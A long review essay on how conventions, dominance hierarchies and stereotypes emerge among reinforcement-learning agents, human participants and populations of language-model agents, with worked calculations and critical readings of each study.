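Chicken Coop is the version of the game that Rachum and colleagues built for larger groups. Its six agents make 15 possible pairs, each of which can have its own dominance relationship. In each episode, the agents are randomly paired, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its opponent's identity, a number from 0 to 5. Each agent has its own network, which PPO updates after every 512 episodes, so any two agents meet about 100 times between updates.

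An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their rounds in which it plays hawk. The researchers call the gap between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other their rapport:

rapport = |aggressiveness of A towards B − aggressiveness of B towards A|.

If Anna plays hawk in 95% of her rounds with Ben and he plays it in 10%, their rapport is 0.85. Two agents have a dominance relationship when their rapport is above 0.55, and the more aggressive agent is dominant. Two agents that both play hawk 38% of the time have a rapport of zero.

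The researchers trained 300 populations from scratch, and every one settled into a dominance hierarchy. The populations formed 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations. The agents had the same abilities, rewards and learning algorithm, so nothing about an agent determined in advance whether it would rank high or low.

In 231 of the 248 distinct hierarchies, the agents formed a straight line, in which the first dominates everyone, the second dominates everyone but the first, and so on. The other 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Six agents can form 720 different lines. If all of these were equally likely and each cyclic hierarchy appeared once, the remaining 283 populations should have produced about 234 different lines, which is close to the 231 observed. The order therefore seems to have been arbitrary.

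The scarcity of cycles is harder to explain. Only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies have no cycles, so if each pair had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss, the chance of getting one of them would have been about 2%. An agent's success against one opponent must therefore affect how it does against others. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. *Game theory in biology* defines them as changes, after a win or loss against one opponent, in an individual's tendency to beat others it has never met.

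*Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) contrasts this explanation with more sophisticated ones, such as animals watching one another's fights. Chicken Coop agents cannot watch other pairs, but each uses a single network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one can make it more likely to play hawk against the rest.

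### Who gains from the order

The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels because every opponent counts equally. An agent that plays hawk against three of its five opponents and dove against the other two is aggressive 60% of the time. Rachum and colleagues describe the steps as sixths, but with five opponents they should be fifths. Agents in a cycle can share a level and leave other levels empty. The payoffs below assume that every agent sticks to its role.

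| Opponents dominated | Rounds playing hawk | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 |
| No convention | 38% | −0.77 |

Within any one pair, the subordinate would be better off without the convention. Across the whole group, though, only the agent at the bottom is worse off with it, because dominating even one opponent makes up for yielding to the other four. If the hierarchy has a cycle at the bottom, every agent dominates at least one other, so they all gain.

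The agents would average 1.5 points each if they took turns playing hawk, but they have no memory of the previous round and no changing signal to show whose turn it is.

A dominance order does not always last, however. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Biologists have also seen ranks change in animal groups.

### When agents cannot tell who they face

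To test whether agents need to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. They varied the chance of replacement from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained ten populations at each level. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the lower their rapport.

Agents that can't recognise each other can still differ in how aggressive they are. With these payoffs, two agents could always play hawk and the other four always play dove, and no agent would gain by being the only one to switch. Each hawk would average 2 points, because four of its five opponents would give way. Eight of the 15 pairs would then have a rapport of 1. But the two hawks would crash whenever they met, and the four doves would have no order among themselves. Agents that know who they are facing can settle these pairs too.

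Once the order is in place, recognizing an opponent by its number should matter most for agents in the middle. The top agent plays hawk against everyone and the bottom agent plays dove against everyone, so neither needs to know which opponent it faces.

### Hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens that other researchers had watched for two days. When they averaged aggressiveness by rank, the levels were similarly spaced in agents and hens, and the order varied from group to group in both.

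They also compared 30 populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were least often involved in cycles.

These likenesses are weak evidence that agents and animals form hierarchies in the same way. The even spacing among the agents follows from arithmetic, since they meet all their opponents equally often. The pattern of cycles could also arise by chance. If cycles tend to join three neighbouring ranks, a hierarchy of 12 has ten places where a cycle can occur. The top rank belongs to only one of these, while most middle ranks belong to three. The researchers also chose the learning rate that made the agents match the mice most closely.

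### Moving experienced agents into a new group

For the transmission experiment, Rachum and colleagues first trained ten populations of six agents until each had a settled dominance order. From each population they drew between zero and four experienced agents at random and put them in a new group, filling the remaining places with untrained agents. They repeated this 30 times for each combination of population and number of experienced agents. The newcomers took over the numbers of the agents they replaced, so a newcomer might become number 3 in a group whose experienced agents had always dominated the previous number 3.

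A newcomer soon has reason to yield to a veteran that plays hawk against the newcomer's number. Rachum and colleagues describe this as enforcement, because a subordinate that plays hawk against its superior usually ends up with −10. The superior loses 10 as well, but no agent has to pursue punishment as a separate goal, because the superior has already learned to play hawk against that number.

The paper describes training only the newcomers, which suggests that the veterans no longer learned. If so, this made the order harder to overturn. An untrained newcomer plays hawk about half the time. Against it, a dominant veteran loses an average of 2.5 points by playing hawk and only 1 by playing dove, so a veteran that was still learning would have had some reason to back down before the newcomer learned to yield.

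The researchers set a more demanding test than whether newcomers yielded to the right veterans. Their measure, transmission fidelity, counts only pairs of newcomers:

fidelity = pairs of newcomers with the same dominant number as before / all pairs of newcomers.

With two veterans and four newcomers, there are six such pairs. The median fidelity was 80%, or roughly five pairs in six. If the newcomers had formed an order of their own, each pair would have had an even chance of matching the original, so the expected fidelity would have been 50%. The groups without veterans serve as a control for this. Only 4 of the 24 ways to rank four newcomers match the original order on at least five pairs, so a match this close would occur by chance one time in six.

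### Why newcomers sort themselves the same way

Winner and loser effects probably explain this result. Enforcement by veterans does not directly explain it, because no veteran takes part when two newcomers meet. Suppose both veterans used to yield to number 1 and dominate number 5. The newcomer that becomes number 1 learns that playing hawk is rewarded, and the one that becomes number 5 learns that it isn't. If these habits carry over to unfamiliar opponents, the new number 1 will dominate the new number 5 when they meet, as the previous number 1 did.

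Similar carry-over appears in models of animal dominance. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated animals spent a season in a group and then met equally strong strangers. The model assumed that they generalised from earlier opponents. Top-ranked animals became more likely to win and lower-ranked ones more likely to lose, with a noticeably larger effect on the lower-ranked animals.

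A rough calculation shows how much of the order could survive in this way. Take two newcomers and K veterans, lined up according to the original order. At least one veteran stands between the two newcomers with probability K/(K + 2). That veteran yields to one newcomer and plays hawk against the other, which teaches them different habits. If no veteran stands between them, the veterans treat both alike and chance decides. The expected fidelity is therefore

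K/(K + 2) + ½ × 2/(K + 2) = (K + 1)/(K + 2).

| Veterans | Expected fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 83% |

For two veterans, the same reasoning gives a median of five pairs in six, very close to what Rachum and colleagues found. Newcomers would need to learn nothing about the old order except how the veterans treat them.

A further experiment could test this explanation by choosing the veterans' ranks. Veterans from third and fifth place would separate almost all the newcomers, so fidelity should be about 92%, but it should fall to 50% with veterans from first and second place, who would dominate all four newcomers alike. No published follow-up appears to have tried this. In the newsletter *Research update* (October 2025), Rachum describes moving from studying agents' social behaviour to working on a technique for finding which moments in training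 most encouraged a given behaviour. Such a technique could show whether newcomers learned to yield to one another from their rounds with veterans.

### How long the order could last

Rachum and colleagues write that the newcomers could in turn teach a third population, and so on indefinitely. They did not test this, and at 80% fidelity the order would soon fade. Suppose each transfer preserves a pair's relationship with a probability of 0.8 and reverses it otherwise. After n transfers, the chance that a pair still matches the original is

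½ + ½ × 0.6ⁿ.

That is 80% after one transfer, 68% after two and 54% after five, barely better than chance. Each population would still have a dominance hierarchy, but no longer the original one.

Replacing one agent at a time should pass on the order much better. A single newcomer meets only veterans, and all five already treat its number in a particular way. By the time the next agent leaves, the first newcomer is a veteran too. The stereotype in the trading task survived the replacement of a fifth of the agents at a time, and a dominance order might survive even more exactly if each replacement came only after the last newcomer had settled in.

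### Known individuals and group labels

Agents need much more memory to maintain a dominance order than to follow a convention based on a label. Six agents have 15 relationships, while 300 have 44,850, and each of the 300 must learn how to treat 299 others. In 512 rounds, an agent in the larger population would meet any particular opponent less than twice on average, but if two colours were equally common, it would meet opponents of each colour about 256 times.

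Animals face the same difficulty. According to *The looks matter*, domestic fowl form stable pecking orders in small groups, apparently by recognising one another and remembering past fights. This recognition becomes hard in large groups, where the birds fight less than expected and seem to tolerate one another more. *Parrot politics* explains that some species instead rely on visible signs of strength, such as the house sparrow's dark bib, which let them judge an opponent without recognising or remembering it. *Is there an evolutionary trade-off between quality signaling and social recognition?* (Sheehan and Bergman, 2016) proposes that signals of quality and recognition of individuals work against each other in evolution.

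Unlike a badge of this kind, an arbitrary colour gives no information about fighting ability. It could still settle games of Chicken between agents of different colours, for example if purple agents always played hawk against teal ones, but not between agents of the same colour. The table compares the possibilities for three purple and three teal agents, assuming that agents of the same colour cannot tell one another apart and keep choosing at random.

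| Convention | Average for all six | Agents worse off than with no convention |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.77 | |
| Purple dominates teal | 0.59 | All three teal agents, at −1.51 each |
| Straight line of individuals | 1.50 | Only the lowest-ranked agent, at −2.00 |

The label is easier to learn, but it brings a smaller gain and leaves half the group worse off. The order of individuals leaves only one agent worse off, though that agent does worse than anyone does under the label.

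Newcomers can also respond to a label because of what it means elsewhere, without any experience of the group. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the same small language model rate film reviews and then see each other's ratings. The copy introduced as a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy introduced as a senior expert and team leader. When Barkett gave the senior title to a weaker model, the title made no difference, and both models changed their ratings about 75% of the time.

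What a newcomer inherits also depends on what the convention attaches to. In the model in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026), agents reproduce, newcomers inherit their parents' ability, mostly from the fitter parent, and differences in ability produce a hierarchy. A newcomer in Chicken Coop inherits no ability. It takes over a number, which works like a label that only one agent can hold at a time, and the veterans treat the newcomer as they treated the number's previous holder.

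The veterans would have learned nothing about a stranger's new number, so their networks would respond to it more or less arbitrarily, as the market decider did when it met sellers with unfamiliar random codes. The stranger might end up anywhere in the order. But the veterans would treat a purple or teal stranger like everyone else of its colour from the first meeting.

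## Whether people behave as the agents do

Unlike the agents that act as sellers and buyer in the trading task, people can dislike a group or want to keep its status low. In their fourth study, Gelpí and colleagues therefore had people play the same game to see whether they would behave like the agents, and whether those more comfortable with inequality would stereotype more.

### The trading game with human players

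The researchers recruited 447 adults online and registered their predictions in advance. About half played a seller and half played the market decider. They excluded people whose answers looked careless, which left 423. Each person played against behaviour recorded in one run of the replacement experiment, either before any replacement, after two rounds of replacement, or after all five.

Every human seller played a minority agent for 200 turns, with the same actions and success rates as the simulated choppers and miners. Sellers couldn't see their identity code, so they had no sign that they belonged to a group. The buyer's guesses followed the decider's recorded guesses about one particular agent over the course of training.

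The recorded decider expected some of these agents to bring what they were good at and others to bring the opposite. People who took the place of the misjudged agents were much less likely to bring the resource they were good at (odds ratio 0.09), and this effect grew in later turns. For example, if the other sellers brought their skilled resource 90% of the time, the misjudged sellers would bring it about 45% of the time. Conforming made sense because it would lead to more sales. Based on the earlier estimate of steps per sale, if a buyer expects the skilled resource only 5% of the time, a seller who keeps offering it would make about 9 sales in 200 turns, and one who switches would make about 22.

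People in the market role saw 150 aliens, one at a time, and guessed whether each had brought wood or stone. Each alien's body was purple, yellow or cyan, depending on its group, and its nametag had its own pattern of 12 pixels. Players increasingly guessed by colour as the game went on. Their odds of guessing the resource an alien was skilled at were about seven times as high for majority aliens as for minority ones. Someone who looked only at colour would produce that ratio by guessing the group's usual resource about 73% of the time. A decider that maximised its reward would guess the usual resource every time, so people stereotyped less consistently, though the average includes early turns when they were still learning.

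The players could hardly have judged the aliens individually. The recordings came from a population of 300, so if all the agents had come to market equally often, a player would have met about 118 different aliens and seen a familiar one in only about 32 of the 150 turns. The simulated decider had enough experience to learn 300 individuals but still relied on the label. This game can't show whether people would do the same with that much experience.

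### Mistaking behaviour for skill

After the game, the market players estimated what share of each group had its main skill. They overestimated by 6.1 percentage points after two rounds of replacement and by 19.3 points after five. The true share among choppers and miners should have been about 60% after two rounds and 50% after five, so the players' estimates were probably around 66% and 69%. Both are close to 67%, the true share before any replacement. People who joined at different stages seem to have formed much the same belief, even as the groups' actual skills evened out.

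The mistake is understandable, because players saw what the aliens brought but not how well they gathered it. A miner who has given in and brings wood looks just like a chopper. Players who thought the main skill was more common also guessed by colour more often.

On average, the players rated the aliens' world 3.33 out of 5 for fairness. Forty-one per cent called it somewhat or very fair, 13% called it somewhat unfair, and nobody called it very unfair. Gelpí and colleagues write that most participants believed they were looking at a fair society, but these figures show only that more people found it fair than unfair.

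People may infer traits from roles in the same way outside the laboratory. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a study across many nations. Where women had more political power, people saw women as more caring than men, but not more assertive. The researchers think this is probably because women who head government agencies tend to run those for families and children, not finance or defence.

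### Attitudes to inequality

Each player also filled in three questionnaires. One measured system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate. Another measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. The third measured basic social justice orientations, which are views on how a society ought to distribute what it has. Gelpí and colleagues predicted that none of these attitudes would affect how much people stereotyped.

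They measured effects in log-odds and counted anything between −0.18 and 0.18, a change of up to about 20% in the odds, as negligible. In the table, a positive effect means less difference between majority and minority aliens. The last column gives a rough translation of each effect, applied to the average odds ratio of 7.2. It assumes that all three effects use the same sign convention and refer to one standard deviation.

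| Higher score on | Effect | 95% interval | Odds ratio for someone with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System justification | −0.12 | −0.18 to −0.06 | 8.1 |
| Social dominance | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 6.9 |
| Social justice | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.34 | 5.5 |

The results for system justification and social dominance were negligible, in line with the prediction, but the interval for system justification excludes zero. If the signs match, people who scored higher on system justification stereotyped slightly more, as a theory based on motives would expect.

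The prediction failed for social justice. People with higher scores distinguished less between majority and minority aliens. Gelpí and colleagues doubt that they were ignoring colour on principle, because those players found the game fairer than others did. The researchers also point out that these players made more errors about majority aliens without making fewer about minority ones. This second point is weak because, by the end of the simulation, minority agents were offering both resources about equally often, so any guess about them would be right about half the time. The score is also hard to interpret, since the questionnaire covers several principles, such as equality, need and reward for effort, which can conflict.

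Even players with high social justice scores stereotyped a good deal. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that stereotypes of this kind can persist without biased motives. In their explanation, players took the difference between the groups to be real, so egalitarian attitudes gave them no reason to object to it.

### What "unnecessary" leaves open

The simulations had already shown that stereotypes can form without any motive against a group. The human study adds that people respond to the same pressures in a similar way. Such motives could still be a major cause of stereotypes in real societies, and the study provides little evidence about how much they contribute.

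Such motives were unlikely to apply strongly to the aliens. System justification is about defending one's own society, and social dominance is about the ranking of groups one knows. The market players belonged to none of the alien groups and gained nothing if one group did better than another. One would therefore expect a weak correlation here even if the same attitudes strongly influenced judgements about race or class.

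All the recordings also came from a single run, so the study had hundreds of players but only one simulated society. Tang and colleagues had found that minority agents conformed heavily in some societies and hardly at all in others. A different run might therefore have given the players much less to learn.

The use of recordings matters most, because it removed the feedback loop in the theory. A player who guessed "stone" for every purple alien could not make purple aliens bring more stone, and a seller who kept offering stone could not change what the buyer expected. The study shows that people adapt to an expectation, and separately that they form expectations from behaviour that has already been adapted in this way. Gelpí and colleagues write that players' egalitarian attitudes were unable to prevent unequal outcomes, but nothing the players did could have changed the aliens' outcomes.

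The researchers also expected people to support a convention less if they knew it was arbitrary. They did not test this by telling some players why the groups differed, which would have given players with egalitarian motives a reason to act on them.

### Two students dividing up chores

An older experiment did connect the two sides. In *On the self-perpetuating nature of stereotypes about women and men* (Skrypnek and Snyder, 1982), a man and a woman divided tasks by signalling their choices to each other with lights. The researchers told some of the men that their partner was male, others that she was female, and the rest nothing.

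Women whose partners believed they were men ended up with more masculine tasks, both when the man had first choice in negotiations and later when the woman did. This did not depend on how masculine or feminine the women had described themselves.

Unlike the simulated sellers, these women started with habits and an idea of who they were, yet they still changed their behavior in response to a stranger whose belief about them the researchers had chosen. The men also came to the experiment already associating some jobs with men and others with women, whereas the market decider has to learn every association from sales.

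### A replication that failed

McDonald and Toussaint (2003), in *Questioning the Generality of Behavioral Confirmation to Gender Role Stereotypes*, repeated the experiment with 36 pairs of students and added male targets. The judge in each pair was always a man, and he read a made-up profile that described his partner as either an athletic, assertive "John" or a shy, gentle "Karen". Women chose more feminine tasks and men more masculine ones, and the judge's belief about his partner's gender made no significant difference to those choices.

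McDonald and Toussaint explain this by self-verification, the tendency to act in line with one's view of oneself. They cite an experiment by Swann and Ely in which people reliably confirmed another person's expectation only if that person was sure of it and they were unsure of their view of themselves. Miners in the trading task also resist a weak expectation, but they do so because of what they earn rather than how they see themselves.

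The failed replication is weaker evidence than it looks, because with nine pairs in each condition it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. In all four comparisons of final choices, targets believed to be women chose slightly more feminine tasks, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, while actual women and men differed by 7 to 12 points. The judging partners' own choices in the first phase also did not differ significantly between those expecting John and those expecting Karen, so they may not have acted on the profile, which would have left the targets little to confirm.

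Evidence from schools also poses a difficulty for the simulations. McDonald and Toussaint cite a long-term study by Smith, Jussim and Eccles, who found that the effects of teachers' early expectations on pupils generally faded. In the trading task, the effects of early expectations grew instead. One possible reason is that a pupil gets a new teacher every year, and each may have different expectations, while a miner faces the same buyer on every turn.

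### Stereotypes rebuilt from memory

Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Many mickles make a muckle*, tested whether gender stereotypes could return to a group that started without them. The group's members appeared only in photographs, so they could not adapt to what participants expected of them. A participant studied the faces of 16 supposed colleagues, each described by two stereotypically feminine traits (such as caring), two stereotypically masculine ones (such as arrogant) and two neutral ones. The participant then tried to pick each person's six traits from a list of 48. Their choices, including any mistakes, became the study material for the next participant, and so on for four generations.

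Participants did not know they were part of a chain, so they had nobody to persuade or entertain. People who retold stories in earlier studies, by contrast, might have shaped them for a listener.

The first three experiments had 16 chains each, and the fourth had 64. If the traits had stayed balanced, a third of the traits given to each face would have fitted the stereotype of its sex and a third would have gone against it. The table shows the actual shares in the first and fourth generations.

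| Setting | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed teams | 31% → 39% | 36% → 36% |
| Teams with feminine-sounding names | 36% → 41% | 34% → 29% |
| Teams with masculine-sounding names | 36% → 44% | 32% → 27% |
| Masculine-sounding names, new faces | 35% → 41% | 33% → 28% |
| Masculine-sounding names, faces of one sex only | 33% → 36% | 34% → 37% |

By the fourth generation, traits that fitted the stereotype clearly outnumbered those that didn't in the three settings that combined both sexes with a gendered team name. In their abstract, Dallimore and colleagues describe the resulting groups as "rife" with stereotypes. That is a strong word, since even in the third row the average face went from two fitting and two contrary traits to about 2.6 and 1.6. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and most participants in the first two experiments were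 women.

The change came mainly from mistakes. Participants got more traits wrong than right throughout. In the first generation of the first three experiments, wrong answers were as likely to go against the stereotype as to fit it. By the fourth generation, 26% of all answers were mistakes that fitted the stereotype and 18% were mistakes that didn't. Later participants also added more bias of their own than earlier ones, so the stereotype reinforced itself even though nobody acted on it.

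A company that replaced all its staff at once might still keep its stereotypes, because the new employees, unlike untrained agents, would already know the stereotypes of the society around them.

People can also invent stereotypes in this way. In *The Spontaneous Formation of Stereotypes via Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2014), traits assigned at random to aliens became tied to visible categories as participants passed the information down a chain. By the end of one chain, participants agreed that green aliens were arrogant and red ones were shy, and could apply the pattern to aliens they had never seen. A pattern based on colour is easier to remember than a separate list of traits for each alien.

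### Motive and mechanism

None of these experiments needed hostile participants, and neither the memory chains nor the game in which people chose helpers in Toma City needed coordination. By the argument that Gelpí and colleagues apply to motives, coordination is therefore unnecessary too. In a real society, several causes could act at once. *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* proposes one way they could combine, in which hearing a stereotype affects what people learn from meeting members of the group, whether or not they agree with the stereotype.

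Gelpí and colleagues apply their account to the gender-equality paradox, the finding that men and women are more divided by occupation in more egalitarian countries. Some researchers take this as evidence that the sexes have different interests and follow them when free to. Gelpí and colleagues reply that a choice can look free and still be a response to what others expect. Their experiments show that this is possible, but not that it explains the pattern between countries. Researchers can't learn from occupational records alone what people would have chosen if others had expected something else.

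## Conventions in populations of language models

Unlike untrained reinforcement-learning agents, language models bring habits to a new group, as people do, because they have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They also adapt differently from the agents in the trading task, because the numbers in a model's network don't change during the experiment. The agent's experience is instead added to its context, the text that the model receives each time it has to act. If the agent's last partner chose M, the next prompt includes that fact, and the same network may give a different answer.

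Two agents that run on the same model differ only in the text they are given and the randomness in their replies. Deleting an agent's history turns it back into a newcomer. According to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the norms that emerge among such agents depend on the model's built-in tendencies, the wording of the prompt and how faithfully agents retain their history.

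### The naming game

Ashery and colleagues studied these agents with the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random. Each receives a prompt with the rules, ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings, showing both agents' choices and its own score. Each then picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents earn 100 points; otherwise both lose 50.

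The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group, so no agent has a reason to aim for general agreement, but the groups still reached it. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one became dominant. In groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all agents used the same letter by round 15. If a round has 24 meetings, as in the team's later work, that is about 30 meetings per agent. Groups running on Llama 2 70B took longer. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

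### A preference that appears only in groups

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although any letter would work equally well and so each should win about equally often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M. They had single agents with empty records choose a letter thousands of times, and then ran 40 groups for each model.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
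|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

No model's first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet the Llama groups nearly always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

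The bias comes from how a model reacts to particular records of past meetings. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeats a letter that worked and drops one that failed, whichever letter it was. After two failures, agents favor M. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M goes back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same record but the letters swapped goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents choose M about 56% of the time. M therefore succeeds more often, and each success makes agents more likely to play it again.

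So the bias is present in single agents after all. It doesn't show when their records are empty, which is how the researchers tested them, but the right record brings it out. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, worked out a model's response to every possible record. Each meeting can go four ways, so with up to five remembered meetings there are

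1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

records. Having stored the model's probabilities for each one, the researchers could simulate populations of thousands without running the model again.

These experiments used pairs of words instead of letters. In populations of 24 agents, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had almost the same leaning. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

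Larger populations were more predictable. In a small group, the word that gets ahead in the first few meetings usually becomes the convention, but in a large group these early accidents cancel out and the model's own tendencies determine the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. A shared word isn't a stereotype, though, because no agent treats anyone differently as a result.

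### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its letter. They started groups in full agreement and made some agents always play the other letter. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to make everyone else switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
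| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M on their own. At the other extreme, the 16 committed Llama 2 agents were no longer a minority.

A simple rule shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whichever letter most of its last five partners played. Let c be the committed share of the population and x the share of all choices that go to the new letter. An ordinary agent plays the new letter if at least three of its five partners did, which has probability

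P(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

In a large population, x settles where

x = c + (1 − c)P(x).

If 10% of agents are committed, x stops at about 11%, because an ordinary agent rarely meets three of them in five meetings. If 20% are committed, some ordinary agents switch, which makes others more likely to switch, and x keeps rising until everyone has changed. The threshold is about 17%, or four agents in 24. Claude's threshold of five agents is close to that and is the same for both letters, as expected from a model with little preference between them. The Llama models' thresholds fall both above and below 17%. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which the threshold for people was about 25%.

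### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been trained on descriptions of such games and be reproducing the published results. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models, including some from the original study, recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge.

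Barrie and Törnberg also criticised a rule in the program under which two agents that match keep only the letter they matched on. The rule makes later matches more likely whatever the model does.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended this rule as a standard part of the naming game. The rule helps pairs agree, but different pairs may settle on different letters and then delay wider agreement by sticking to them. When the researchers asked models whether they faced one player or a population, every model assumed one player. An agent that followed the textbook advice would keep repeating its first success, and a committed minority could never change that agent's choice. Knowing the game would also give a model no reason to settle on M.

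The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how a minority overturns it, but less so about how the group comes to agree at all. A group can reach agreement if its members simply repeat what worked and copy their partner after a failure, and a model could have learned that rule from any text on coordination. The agents in Shoham and Tennenholtz's driving model reached agreement using a similarly simple rule.

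The outcome is a convention despite the models' prior knowledge, just as keeping to the right is a convention even among drivers who understand why everyone does it. But the experiment can't show that language models would form a convention in a situation unlike anything they had read about.

### Memory and who meets whom

In these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed neighbours. They used eight networks. In the four they call decentralised, short chains of neighbours linked any two agents. In the four they call centralised, the chains were longer and agents tended to form clusters. Agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

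| Network | Meetings remembered | Meetings until the pattern settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

The centralised groups with long memories settled fastest but did not agree on a single letter, because each cluster kept its own. Longer memories left more letters in use in both kinds of network, much as long histories had kept Lipowska and Lipowski's grid of agents split into patches. Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners less often, probably because their records mixed letters from different clusters.

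Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of the agents' choices. In one, an agent predicts its partner's next letter from what partners recently played. In the other, it favours whichever letter has earned it the most. The first explanation fitted better, so in this game the agents behaved more like people forming expectations about others than like reinforcement learners.

The researchers showed 240 of the agents' records to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94%. Groups running on those models might still behave differently, because small differences can build up over hundreds of meetings.

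In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) found large differences even within one family of models. Their groups of ten agents had to agree on one of ten invented words. None of the 45 groups without a record of past meetings finished in agreement. When partners were chosen at random, every group with a record reached agreement, though some later lost it.

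In 72 matched pairs of runs, every group of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B agents reached agreement at some point. Every 14B group lost its agreement at least once, and only 31 agreed at the end. Three of the 32B groups lost their agreement, but all 72 agreed at the end. This may be partly because the 14B model is more sensitive to its latest meeting. When a record showed four partners using one word and the most recent partner using another, the 14B model favoured the most recent word in 69% of tests, compared with 3% for the 32B model.

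The choice of partners could also prevent agreement altogether. In 27 runs with four models, the program gave every agent a partner in every round but always paired agents with similar preferences, and none of these groups agreed.

All these agents earned points for matching each other's choices. No rule rewards this on Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents with more than two million members. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents there hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and that the network formed no lasting consensus about which agents or posts were influential. They studied the content of posts, not conventions as such, but their results suggest that contact alone is not enough to produce shared behaviour.

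### Workers known only by number

In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) tested whether language-model agents also form expectations about one another. Their simulated workplace identified workers by number instead of name. In every episode, the program gave each worker a random job, such as data scientist, manager, rehabilitation counsellor or janitor. Every worker had an 80% chance of success at every job. The program announced the results, the workers exchanged messages, and at the end they judged which jobs suited whom. In some runs, another agent then became the boss and assigned jobs based on what had happened so far.

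The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet. One of the measures, the role stereotyping index, is

(highest category score / total score) × ln N,

where N is the number of job categories. With four categories, an even spread scores 0.35 and complete concentration 1.39. The average was about 0.7 with random assignment and 0.9 with a boss, which puts roughly 50% and 65% of the total in the top category. Workers' judgements also agreed more closely when there was a boss.

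Guo and Xu do not compare these scores with what chance would produce, although jobs assigned at random are bound to be uneven over a few episodes. The gap between the two conditions is better evidence than either score alone. But a worker whom the boss keeps sending to clean does gain more experience of cleaning, though not more talent for it. A language model used to read the logs found stereotypes in at least 98% of runs in both conditions, so its judgments can't show whether the boss made a difference.

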